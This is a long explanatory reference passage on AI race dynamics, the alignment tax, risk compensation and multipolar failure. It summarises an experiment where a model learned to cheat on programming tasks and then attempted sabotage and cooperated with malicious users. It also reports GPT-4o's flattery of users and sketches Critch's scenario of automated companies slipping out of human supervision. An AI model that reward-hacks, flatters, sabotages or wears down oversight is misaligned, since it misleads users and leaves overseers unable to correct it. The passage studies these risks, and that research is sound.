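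Calling AI competition a race also suggests that it has a finish line. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* observes that American car policy isn't about beating China in a car race. AI has a finish line only under special assumptions, such as that careful companies must reach a dangerous level of capability before careless ones do. Askell and colleagues considered such an endpoint speculative, but they thought a race just to stay ahead could have similar effects, especially if the leaders were close together.

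Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analysed such an endless race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose how fast to advance at every moment, while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed, slower rate. If the more capable firm passes the threshold, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold each other to a pattern in which the leader pauses to let safety catch up. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both favour restraint. Selfish firms can therefore slow down without a government, but a firm that underestimates the risk will keep racing.

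This model reverses the 2013 finding about information. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In the one-round race, a leader that learns a rival is close can respond only by cutting its own safety. When the race continues, a firm can use the same information to respond to a broken agreement, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating. AI companies have now competed for years, so the later result is probably the better guide.

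### Whether talk of a race can create one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that either an actual AI race or simply describing AI development as a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely. They looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration instead.

Others also objected to the race narrative, mostly as applied to the United States and China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says American fears of losing the race began in 2017, when China announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and blames the narrative for crowding out policy and damaging international cooperation. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argues that the idea of an AI arms race misjudges the risks and creates significant new ones. The essay in Lawfare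 complains that the narrative turns every policy choice into a zero-sum race.

The natural reply is that describing an incentive is different from creating it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded that the race rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as research groups competing for scarce talent and governments announcing national ambitions. If the pressure is real, relieving it requires studying it. Askell and colleagues still accepted part of the objection. They warned against needlessly adversarial language and against treating companies as if they cared only about profit, because doing so could make them behave that way.

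The payoffs above help show when the objection matters. In the original version, a company cuts corners whatever it believes about the other, so only changing the payoffs will help, not changing the story. Once *c* has fallen to 2, a company is careful if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be careful too. A convincing story that everyone is racing is then enough to make it race. Loose talk is therefore most harmful where cooperation is achievable, and the claim that no company can risk slowing down alone is an example of such talk.

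### Models and evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent models have mostly strengthened the theoretical case. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they can expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. This happens because a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it races, so it may as well try to win, as Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result, in which the shared catastrophe doesn't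 affect when firms choose to move.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that limiting firms' resources can increase risk. When there are only a few firms, they may put part of any extra resources into safety and lower the risk.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate the danger of racing by modelling the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories cross this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing power they may devote to capability research, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent.

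The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the commercial contest so that racing laboratories would put half their computing power into capability research. The model therefore isn't evidence that laboratories will race, but it is more useful for separating two reasons they might. They are competing for a prize, and each bears only part of the danger it adds. Averaged over the two orders in which these reasons can be removed from the model, competition for the prize explains about 65 percent of the extra risk from racing, and the second reason explains the rest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, competition's share is 44 percent.

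Gan's model also shows that slowing down helps if people use the extra time to learn how to make AI safe. But if the danger comes only from having powerful systems in use, and slower development adds no safety knowledge beyond what would come with time anyway, delay can increase the risk by adding months of exposure.

Gan found that rivals may slow down when one company does, as did Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In Gan's calibration, though, rivals only partly match the slowdown, and one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them.

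There is less evidence about how people behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. The unsafe choice also earned more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

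The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a 90 percent maximum were about as reckless as those facing 60 percent, and a separate measure of risk appetite did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe play, but that result was statistically fragile.

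This pattern fits the collective action account, in which companies respond to each other. But the experiment can't show that competition reduces safety, because every player had a competitor. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the theory is about a disaster that would harm everyone.

Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on an outside review that found leading companies had backed away from some of their safety protocols. Competition would explain this, but so would cost or a change of mind about which protocols were useful.

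That summer the companies began to describe the problem in the theorists' terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view that progress might soon demand a slowdown and that no lab could risk slowing down alone. In September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Huamani and Chan, in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), pointed out that any of them could in theory have slowed down at any time. But each lab's proposal depended on the other labs and, to an extent, on the government. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at the time.

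A company caught in a collective action problem would behave this way, asking for a rule that binds everyone and keeping up its own pace until it gets one. An established company that wanted regulation to keep out newcomers would do the same, and some critics read the September statements that way. A company could have both motives, and its public support for a common rule is poor evidence of how much safety work it has given up because of its rivals.

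## Whether developers would pay for safety

A safe method reduces the danger only if the developers who matter use it. Whether they do depends partly on how much money, time or performance they would have to give up, and partly on how much those would have helped them in the race.

In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe wanted researchers to estimate how much safety developers get for what they put into it, a relationship he called the "safety production function". The inputs include money, talent, computing power, time for evaluation, and norms that encourage people to report risks. They also include limits on the system itself, because a slower or narrower system may be easier to make safe. He also asked whether the effort has to come early or late in development. Late effort is probably harder to protect from competition, since by then a company has an almost finished product it could be selling.

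Dafoe sorted views about the problem's difficulty by how much reliable safety would add to the cost of development. On a $1 billion project, his "easy" class (1 to 10 percent) would add $10 million to $100 million. Most developers who believed in the danger would presumably pay that, and governance would mainly have to deal with the few who did not.

In the "medium" class (10 to 100 percent), much more depends on institutions, and Dafoe distinguished four views of what would happen. Companies may already have good enough incentives, as they do when they build bridges. They may gain those incentives after a few accidents lead to lawsuits and regulation, although this works only if recoverable accidents happen before an unrecoverable one. The incentives may stay imperfect while humanity muddles through, as it has with nuclear weapons. Or profit, power and overconfidence may make developers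 too impatient. Drastic changes to governance are needed only if the last view is right.

In the "hard or near impossible" class, safety adds more than 100 percent to a careful developer's budget or schedule, while its rivals avoid the increase. Hardly any developer would accept that alone for long. The world would need either a rule that binds every serious developer or a single joint project, along with some way to catch cheats. The last position Dafoe listed is that nobody knows how hard the problem is.

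Whether a developer will accept a delay for safety depends partly on its lead over rivals, not just on the size of the delay. On a two-year project, a 5 percent delay is about five weeks, enough to lose the lead to a rival three weeks behind. A company with a two-year lead could accept a 50 percent delay and still finish first. Dafoe therefore considered both how much developers must give up for safety and how sharply economic and political rewards rise with performance, especially performance relative to rivals.

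Developers also turn down safety measures for other reasons, even when the measures would barely reduce usefulness. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats lost usefulness as an important predictor of whether a measure is politically feasible, but one that accounts for perhaps less than half of the explanation.

### Lowering the tax or paying it

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, used what is now the usual term, "alignment tax", in "Current Work in AI Alignment", a talk in San Francisco in August 2019. He meant the gap between an AI that is robustly trying to do what he wants and the most capable AI he could have had instead. Wiktionary's entry for the term lists no earlier example, though Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky.

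LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to the maximum tax, where aligning a system makes it useless. Between these extremes, whether delay or lost performance matters more depends on how the system is used. An AI that does safety research inside a company does not have to beat a competitor's product, so somewhat worse performance may be tolerable, but a long delay could let capability research get ahead of safety research.

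The main slide in Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019) divides the work of dealing with the tax in two. Technical researchers can reduce it, either by making easily aligned kinds of algorithm competitive or by finding ways to align the algorithms that developers already use. Other people can get developers to pay it. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* lists two ways to do this, persuading individual developers and helping groups of them coordinate. A government could also pay. According to the University of Chicago, the economists who modelled a race between AI firms saw merit in a public project designed to put safety ahead of speed.

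This division gave governance a specific role in a plan centred on alignment. In a comment on Christiano's post, Rohin Shah said one part of policy work was improving the ability to pay technical taxes and the other was handling AI's wider effects.

Technical work and coordination can partly substitute for each other. Suppose developers will accept a cost of 10 percent, but the only safe method costs 20 percent. The method becomes acceptable if researchers halve its cost, or if others use coordination to double the cost developers will accept.

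The two-team race of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives the same result under competition. The following extension, which is this reference's own, lets a unit of safety cost *k* units of capability instead of one. A follower that is behind by *D* can now overtake only with a safety level just below *s* − *D*/*k*, where *s* is the leader's level. By the same comparison as before, with *e* again standing for enmity, overtaking pays if

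*s* − *D*/*k* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/(*k* × *e*).

The leader therefore chooses the smaller of 1 and *D*/(*k* × *e*). With a lead *D* of 0.2, an enmity *e* of 0.5 and the original cost *k* of 1, its safety level is 0.4. Halving either the cost or the enmity raises that level to 0.8. The two changes also have the same effect on average across all the leads that chance might produce. For two teams that know each other's capability, with an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, the chance of disaster falls from 42 percent to 23 percent if either the cost or the enmity is halved, and to 12 percent if both are.

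The substitution has limits. When the teams are almost level, with a lead of 0.01, halving both quantities raises the leader's safety only from 0.02 to 0.08. A race that close is safe only if the safety method requires almost no sacrifice or the teams barely mind losing. Coordination also cannot supply a method that nobody has invented. The two kinds of work can reinforce each other, because a company gains less by breaking a safety agreement when keeping it requires little sacrifice.

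### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

In this model of the race, making safety cheaper never makes a disaster more likely, partly because the winner gets the same reward however capable its system is. Real developers also choose how capable a system to build, and they may use a safety improvement to build a more capable one.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied this possibility in a 2022 working paper, "Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research". Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduced an interactive version of their model with a puzzle. Suppose safety researchers discover how to align many systems with little loss of performance, and they tell every company and government. The puzzle is why the systems that companies deploy a few years later are as risky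 as before.

The explanation is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. In the model, each company picks a point on a curve that shows the best performance available at each level of safety. A breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but it also lets a company reach higher performance at the risk it used to accept. If its rivals do so, the company has to follow or fall behind. Drivers with seatbelts usually lose only part of the safety benefit by taking more risk, but Modeling Cooperation points out that competing companies can lose all of it.

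Whether safety improvements lower risk depends on how close companies already are to a performance boundary, the level beyond which further performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies at the boundary cannot practically increase performance, so any safety improvement lowers the risk. Companies well below it, which are holding back performance because they are somewhat careful, may respond to a small improvement by holding back less. Total safety then rises only once alignment is cheap enough for them to reach the boundary. Small safety improvements therefore do the most good among reckless companies, which are already close to the boundary.

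Making safety cheaper can even increase the world's risk, but in this model only under quite restrictive assumptions. The improvement has to work at every level of performance, and who wins has to depend on a particular formula. Modeling Cooperation thinks this case is highly unlikely in practice. For technical researchers, the more worrying result is the milder one, in which their work succeeds but the risk stays the same.

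Safety improvements can backfire more easily in a related model of governments. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose technical knowledge grows unpredictably. In each period, a state can wait until it understands a technology better, use a weaker but safer version, or use the most capable version it can build. Improving safety can raise the total risk because it can lead states to use versions they would otherwise have avoided. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always help.

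That level is lower when enmity is high, since hostile states need less encouragement to use the dangerous versions. This complicates the idea that technical work and coordination are substitutes. Reducing enmity never increases the risk in this model, but it can mean that a safety improvement must be bigger to do any good.

Risk compensation does not require a rival. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell modelled one laboratory that takes the amount of safety work *S* as given and chooses a level of capability *C*. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−*C*/*S*), which falls with capability and rises with safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the laboratory gets *C* + *v*, where *v* is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. An extra unit of capability raises this payoff by a proportion 1/(*C* + *v*) and lowers the chance of survival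 by a proportion 1/*S*. The laboratory stops where the two are equal, at *C* = *S* − *v*, or builds nothing if *S* is below *v*. Setting *v* to 1 gives these results:

| Safety work | Capability chosen | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if capability above 3 is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 83% |

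The laboratory is better off by its own standards in every row, because it uses the benefit of safety work to build more capable systems. But everyone else shares the risk, and people who valued life without AI more highly would want the laboratory to stop sooner. *Safeguarding the Safeguards*, by Guest et al. (2023), calls this gap a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for deployment to benefit society.

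The last column shows why safety work may reduce risk beyond the valley. Trammell's example is aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly and fewer planes would crash. Once planes were good enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer, because there was little to gain from flying more recklessly. How reassuring this is about AI depends on whether extra capability soon stops being valuable, and the companies building AI do not seem to think it will.

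Andrew Critch made a related argument, that research on robustness mainly helps companies deploy sooner. Trammell did not claim that risk compensation is large for AI, and there is some experimental evidence against a large effect. Developers will become more reckless as a technology gets safer only if they respond to how dangerous it is, and the players in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han mostly did not. But the players were not running companies, and a company deciding on a release has safety staff whose job is to tell it about the risk.

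Companies act on the safety they believe they have, which may be more than they have. A commenter on Trammell's essay noted that a project can do net harm if people think it reduces risk much more than it does. In the model above, a laboratory that correctly believes that *S* is 2 survives 61 percent of the time. If it wrongly believes that *S* is 4, it chooses a capability of 3 and survives 22 percent of the time.

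### Training from human feedback

An optimist can reply that nobody will have to force developers to adopt alignment methods, because customers do not want an assistant that ignores their instructions. If aligning a system makes it more useful, the alignment tax is negative and competition speeds up adoption.

Training from human feedback is the best test of this so far. Christiano and other researchers concerned with safety developed an early version in 2017, and companies later applied it to language models, programs that learn to write from enormous amounts of text. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

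In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the method on GPT-3, the company's large language model. People preferred answers from a version trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. For the full-sized model, the extra training took less than 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3, so by that measure it falls in Dafoe's easy class. The method lowered scores on some standard tests, but the team removed most of the loss by mixing in some of the original kind of training. They wanted to avoid the loss because they thought an alignment tax "incentivizes the use of models that are unaligned but more capable".

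OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT, and its main competitors adopted it too, though no law or agreement required them to. The optimists were right on the narrow point that developers will adopt an alignment method that improves their product.

Customers, however, reward behaviour they can see and like. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, a few days after releasing it, because the model flattered people and encouraged their doubts and impulsive plans. By OpenAI's account, a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, and the company released it. As usual, training on human feedback had produced answers that people approved of. The quick withdrawal supports the optimists, since public complaints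 led OpenAI to correct the mistake, but people could complain only because the flattery was so obvious.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes a less visible failure in an experiment at Anthropic. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real ones. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users. Ordinary feedback training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. More varied feedback training helped. Because the researchers supplied the cheating methods, the result is weak evidence of how often this happens by accident. But it shows how a company could have a pleasant product and a misaligned system at the same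 time, and overestimating safety does the most harm in that case.

Trammell suggested that feedback training may already have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable models. This is plausible but hard to check, because nobody can observe what those laboratories would have released without it. The method's success is weak evidence that developers would pay for measures that customers do not notice, such as months of extra testing or a decision not to release a profitable system. Companies have had little commercial reason to abandon feedback training, but they have had more reason to weaken their safety protocols, which the 2026 outside review found them doing.

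## Why aligned systems might still add up to disaster

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger argued that humanity might not survive even if the alignment tax fell to zero, every developer used the best method available, and each AI system did what its owner wanted. They reviewed 29 directions for technical research and considered how each could help or do harm. They wrote for AI researchers who already worried about extinction, and did not try to show that it was likely.

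Critch and Krueger also avoided basing their argument on superintelligence. In their account, the danger begins with "prepotent" AI, meaning technology that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop even if they all agreed to. Such technology need not be generally intelligent, just as a virus can kill a much cleverer animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. Because people need particular air, water, temperatures and food, and machines do not, Critch and Krueger expected most unstoppable changes on that scale to be fatal unless somebody had taken great care to prevent it.

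### From one human and one system to many

Critch and Krueger treated the use of AI as delegation, and sorted it by how many people delegate and how many systems they delegate to. A company or government counts as one human if it is united enough to act like one. The examples in this table are invented:

| | One AI system | Many AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human** | Single/single: a person with an assistant | Single/multi: a company with a fleet of delivery robots |
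| **Many humans** | Multi/single: a city whose residents share a traffic system | Multi/multi: rival companies and countries, each with many systems |

Most research on catastrophic AI risk up to 2020 was about the single/single case, in which one person or group delegates to one AI system. Critch and Krueger thought that success there would soon lead to more stakeholders, more systems, or both, a claim they called the multiplicity thesis. Once one group can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, and members of the group may disagree about how to use it. The group can also make money by selling copies, and rivals who see what the system can do have a strong incentive to build their own.

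This prediction has held up well for existing systems. Several companies now sell similar ones. The Australian Department of Industry's *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) describes organisations as rapidly deploying AI agents and has a section on failures in how agents interact.

It is less clear that having many systems is dangerous. Critch and Krueger offered some evidence that people would cope. Governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer 14 years after scientists discovered the problem, and a community of engineers with no formal hierarchy runs the internet's basic protocols. As evidence against this view, they cited the First World War, in which commanders had not worked out how to fight with the weapons they had, and the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing trading programs helped cause a sudden plunge in American share prices. They did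 not decide between the two views, arguing only that researchers should work on the multi/multi case before the world needs the answers.

The flash crash partly supports them, because making each program more obedient to its owner would not obviously have prevented the crash. But an automatic five-second pause in trading helped stop the fall, and prices soon recovered most of the loss. A fairly crude rule about how the programs interacted was enough, at least in a market where someone had the authority to impose one.

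Safety also gets harder as the number of AI operations grows. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, imagined an operation involving AI that happens a million times and could cause extinction each time. If each operation is safe with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are safe is *p*<sup>1,000,000</sup>. For a 55 percent chance of survival, each operation must be about 99.99994 percent safe. If each is 99.9999 percent safe, the chance of survival falls to 37 percent.

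The result depends heavily on whether the copies fail independently. A million copies of one model may share a flaw or all be free of it. If they were always safe or unsafe together, being 55 percent sure that one copy was safe would be enough. Real copies run in different circumstances, so they would fall somewhere between this case and full independence. The calculation also leaves out any chance to learn from a near miss.

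Smaller harms can add up in a similar way. If a million operations must together do no more than 100 units of damage, such as pollution, each can do only 0.0001 units on average, which may be too little for an owner to notice or a court to punish.

### A disaster without a culprit

In his 2020 post, Critch gave no concrete account of how any of this would kill everyone. He gave several in March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The main one, "The Production Web", begins with software that helps managers run their companies.

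The software can do most of the managers' work. Companies that use it move faster and make better deals, so the rest have to use it too. The most automated companies, in fields such as materials, construction and utilities, increasingly trade with each other, until they can operate without anyone outside the network. They retire their workers with generous packages and replace them with machines. Goods become very cheap.

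Regulators cannot work out how the companies produce so much, because the companies have stopped using banks and pay each other in digital currencies. Board members are no longer sure whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. Legal cases are hard to bring because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, who are doing very well. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, people depend on the companies' facilities, which are also well defended. The companies slowly use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, and humanity dies out.

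Critch then changed the details of the story but kept the same ending. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules, and the stricter countries either loosen their rules or lose influence.

Critch called this kind of pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different moments, and anyone who wanders off hurries to catch up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. Likewise, shutting down or realigning one company's AI would not stop the production web, because a competitor would take over its role. Critch saw structural risk as a closely related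 idea, but thought it drew too little attention to the feedback that keeps such a process going, which in this case is competition.

One way to intervene in the story is to make sure that every company and system strongly prefers not to push people aside. The other is to reduce the competitive pressure and give the companies better ways to cooperate. Critch thought both were valuable and arguably necessary.

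### Are these alignment failures after all?

The story puzzled readers who worked on alignment. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought it described an ordinary alignment failure, in which the management software did not pursue its owners' goals. Paul Christiano agreed and asked what had happened to the shareholders. He argued that an AI trying to benefit its company's owners could compete as hard as any other, then spend the proceeds on what the owners want, which presumably includes having enough oxygen to survive. An aligned AI chief executive would also warn the board about where things were heading.

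Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly, which keeps its decisions close to what the board wants. But the meetings are slow and rival companies are doing without them, so the board tells it to stop asking. It may even warn the board that its decisions will then suit them less well. Every board wants the others to slow down, but none manages to arrange it.

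Christiano considers a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want a textbook case of misalignment. He and Critch were in part describing different causes of the same event. Competition leads the boards to give up supervision, and giving it up is fatal because the software needs so much of it. Christiano has the stronger argument about the story as Critch told it, because a method that let an AI act quickly and still respect its owners' long-term interests would remove the trade-off the boards face. Since everyone dies in the story, the owners' self-interest would be reason enough to avoid that outcome, even if they cared about nobody else.

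Critch's case is stronger if caring about people is a serious competitive handicap, because then even well-aligned companies would have to stop caring or lose. Christiano thought the handicap was tiny. He compared an investor who reinvests 95 percent of their income and spends the rest on human needs with others who all reinvest 99 percent. He estimated that the investor's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income reinvested, the loss is nearer a third.) Either way, the investor would be thousands of times richer than before.

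Critch accepted that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early stages. A faction that cares only about growth could gain influence inside one country, and other countries might copy it to keep up. He also suspected that such factions would find it easier to make deals with each other, because production is a simpler goal than human welfare. Christiano asked for a concrete example and pointed out that a company would normally lose by giving its methods to foreign rivals. Critch answered that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained, but this did not explain why companies serving human interests could not make the same deal.

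Carl Shulman, who had written on AI risk since well before 2016, argued that governments might stop the race. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced a large part of the world's output, and they already regulated companies for much smaller reasons than extinction. If their leaders had honest AI advisers, those advisers would warn them that the race was about to kill them, and there were few enough governments to reach a bargain. Shulman thought that reasonably good single/single alignment would remove most of the risk.

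Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until it killed everyone this century, and at most about a 3 percent chance that a single system or group would take over the world. These were personal estimates, but they explain why he and Shulman wanted different research. Shulman's reply also depends on leaders believing the advice.

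### Scores for ten kinds of research

In a 2020 post, Critch rated existing areas of research by how much he thought further work in each would help humanity survive. He called the scores "entirely subjective". They reflect how he expected anyone to use the results, including people with no interest in safety, so an area can score badly because its uses are harmful or because they are trivial. The two numbers in the middle column give the simplest combination of humans and AI systems that he thought the area applied to.

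| Research area | Humans/AI systems | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | None/one | 1/10 |
| Preference learning (working out what people want) | One/one | 1/10 |
| Training several systems together | None/many | 2/10 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of decision-makers) | None/one | 3/10 |
| Avoiding side effects | One/one | 4/10 |
| Human–robot interaction | One/one | 6/10 |
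| Fairness | Many/one | 6/10 |
| Computational social choice (methods for group decisions) | Many/one | 7/10 |
| Interpretability (understanding how a system reaches its decisions) | One/one | 8/10 |
| Accountability | Many/many | 8/10 |

An area's place in the grid does not fully determine its score. Interpretability ties for the top score despite being in the single/single group. Critch valued it largely because companies and countries that can see into each other's AI systems would find it easier to cooperate. Training several systems together directly addresses the many-system case, but he expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast-moving machines.

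Preference learning and robustness received the two lowest scores, which were the most contentious because both fields were close to the centre of alignment research. Critch expected companies to work on both anyway, to sell products and advertising. The spread of training from human feedback suggests he was largely right about preference learning. He also thought progress in alignment would bring powerful systems into use sooner and leave less time for treaties.

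In a comment on Critch's post, Christiano gave what he considered the standard argument for alignment. AI systems may try to do things that nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. This is less likely to happen if designers can better control what their systems are trying to do. Critch had listed only two uses for alignment, as a metaphor for governing AI and as a way to build systems that would police the world, and Christiano's argument doesn't depend on either.

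Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how companies decide when to release a system. Critch assumed that a company waits until its product is reliable enough, so research on reliability leads to an earlier release but not a more reliable product. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, in which case the research does make the released product more reliable. Suppose a company releases a system once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10, and it now has 4 for each. If safety researchers raise reliability to 6, the company releases the system with speed still at 4. Without their help, it might have waited until speed reached 6 and released the system with reliability still at 4.

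Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he could treat it as the only factor. That is hard to reconcile with his later story, in which boards knowingly accept less control in return for speed, as Christiano pointed out. OpenAI also seems to have weighed more than one factor when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Christiano's further answer to the multi/multi problem was that a method for aligning AI with a person can also align it with a company or a government, and that AI systems representing people can take part in markets and democracies. Critch did not think that giving everyone a stronger assistant would make society as a whole safer, and he thought it might speed up conflicts between people. He wanted systems designed to be visibly fair and easy for outsiders to understand, so that they would fit into society as well as serve their users.

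### Governance demands

Critch thought that technical researchers could do the most for humanity's survival by preparing for "governance demands," his term for social or political pressure for AI to have or avoid certain effects on society. People might demand that AI be fair, or that it not damage elections or cause extinction.

Critch wanted researchers to anticipate such demands 10 to 30 years ahead and find methods that fulfil them. This would legitimise the demands by showing that they are feasible, since lawmakers seldom require what looks impossible. A company can plausibly tell a regulator that nobody could comply if the necessary method is ten years of research away, but that is harder to say once the method has been published. Critch added that researchers must not exaggerate how complete their solutions are, even to help a law pass.

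Critch argued for accountability by comparing technology companies with drug companies. Drug companies need permission to develop viruses, and those that get it must follow standard safety procedures and accept outside audits. In 2020, a technology company could experiment in private with potentially very dangerous software under its own rules. Critch hoped that researchers who studied how to hold an AI system accountable would start to demand accountability from the companies too.

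Koen Holtman, a commenter who had worked for a medical equipment company, doubted that a lack of research was holding regulation back. Makers of medical devices, including devices that contain AI, already have to document their development and testing, and a regulator can keep a product off the market if the process is inadequate. Governments could impose the same rules on other AI companies without new technical methods. This is a good reply when a regulator only needs to know what a company did. It works less well for a requirement such as "this system must not deceive its overseers", because a complete record of the tests is not much use if nobody knows which tests would detect deception.

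Rohin Shah had a different objection: Critch's proposal needed the research that Critch had scored lowest. Most governance demands are for systems with some loosely defined property, such as fairness. To comply, developers have to train a system to behave in a way that has the property and make sure the behaviour persists in unfamiliar conditions. The first task is very close to preference learning, and the second is robustness. Shah expected this combination to be useful within a decade, for example in stopping language systems from passing themselves off as human.

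Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, was frustrated that the post seemed to treat demands for accountability as good by default. He expected many of these demands to be unjust and do little for humanity's survival. An established company can capture its regulator, so that the rules favor it and keep out newcomers. Rules can also come from people who know little about an activity and do not care about its legitimate uses. Critch had praised the European Union's data protection law for giving humanity a bargaining position against technology companies. Filan replied that the EU is not the same as the people of Europe, and that it matters a great deal what the rules require and whose interests they serve.

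Filan conceded that letting many more people make demands of AI companies would probably reduce existential risk, because nearly everyone wants to survive and outsiders may judge a company's technology with less bias than its staff. Critch still thought the European law was a valuable start, but he accepted Filan's conclusion that researchers should support only legitimate demands. Neither offered a way to tell which demands are legitimate, so a researcher who follows Critch's advice has to make a political judgement before starting the technical work.

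### Where the two sides converged

A week after Critch's stories appeared, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he had written some months earlier and said was similar in many ways. Shah reviewed the two together and noted that Critch presented the disaster mainly as a coordination failure and Christiano as an alignment failure. Shah thought that both stories needed both failures and would stop being very plausible if either failure became much less severe, and Critch agreed.

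Shah guessed that one more technical researcher would do more good on alignment than on coordination. But he thought that for any particular person, which subject interested them more mattered much more than this difference. Critch strongly agreed. He objected that almost everyone worried about extinction worked on alignment and almost nobody worked on cooperation, but he said he had never wanted alignment researchers to quit. Christiano said he was not claiming that alignment was the most important thing to work on, and he supported many other ways of helping society deal with future problems.

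By the end, Critch described the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment, which people can solve only if they are good at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano thought they broadly agreed. They still disagreed about whether alignment research mostly brings release dates forward, and about coordination between AI systems. Christiano thought this coordination would be much like coordination between people, so the best preparation was to improve existing institutions. Critch thought it would be different enough to need its own technical research.

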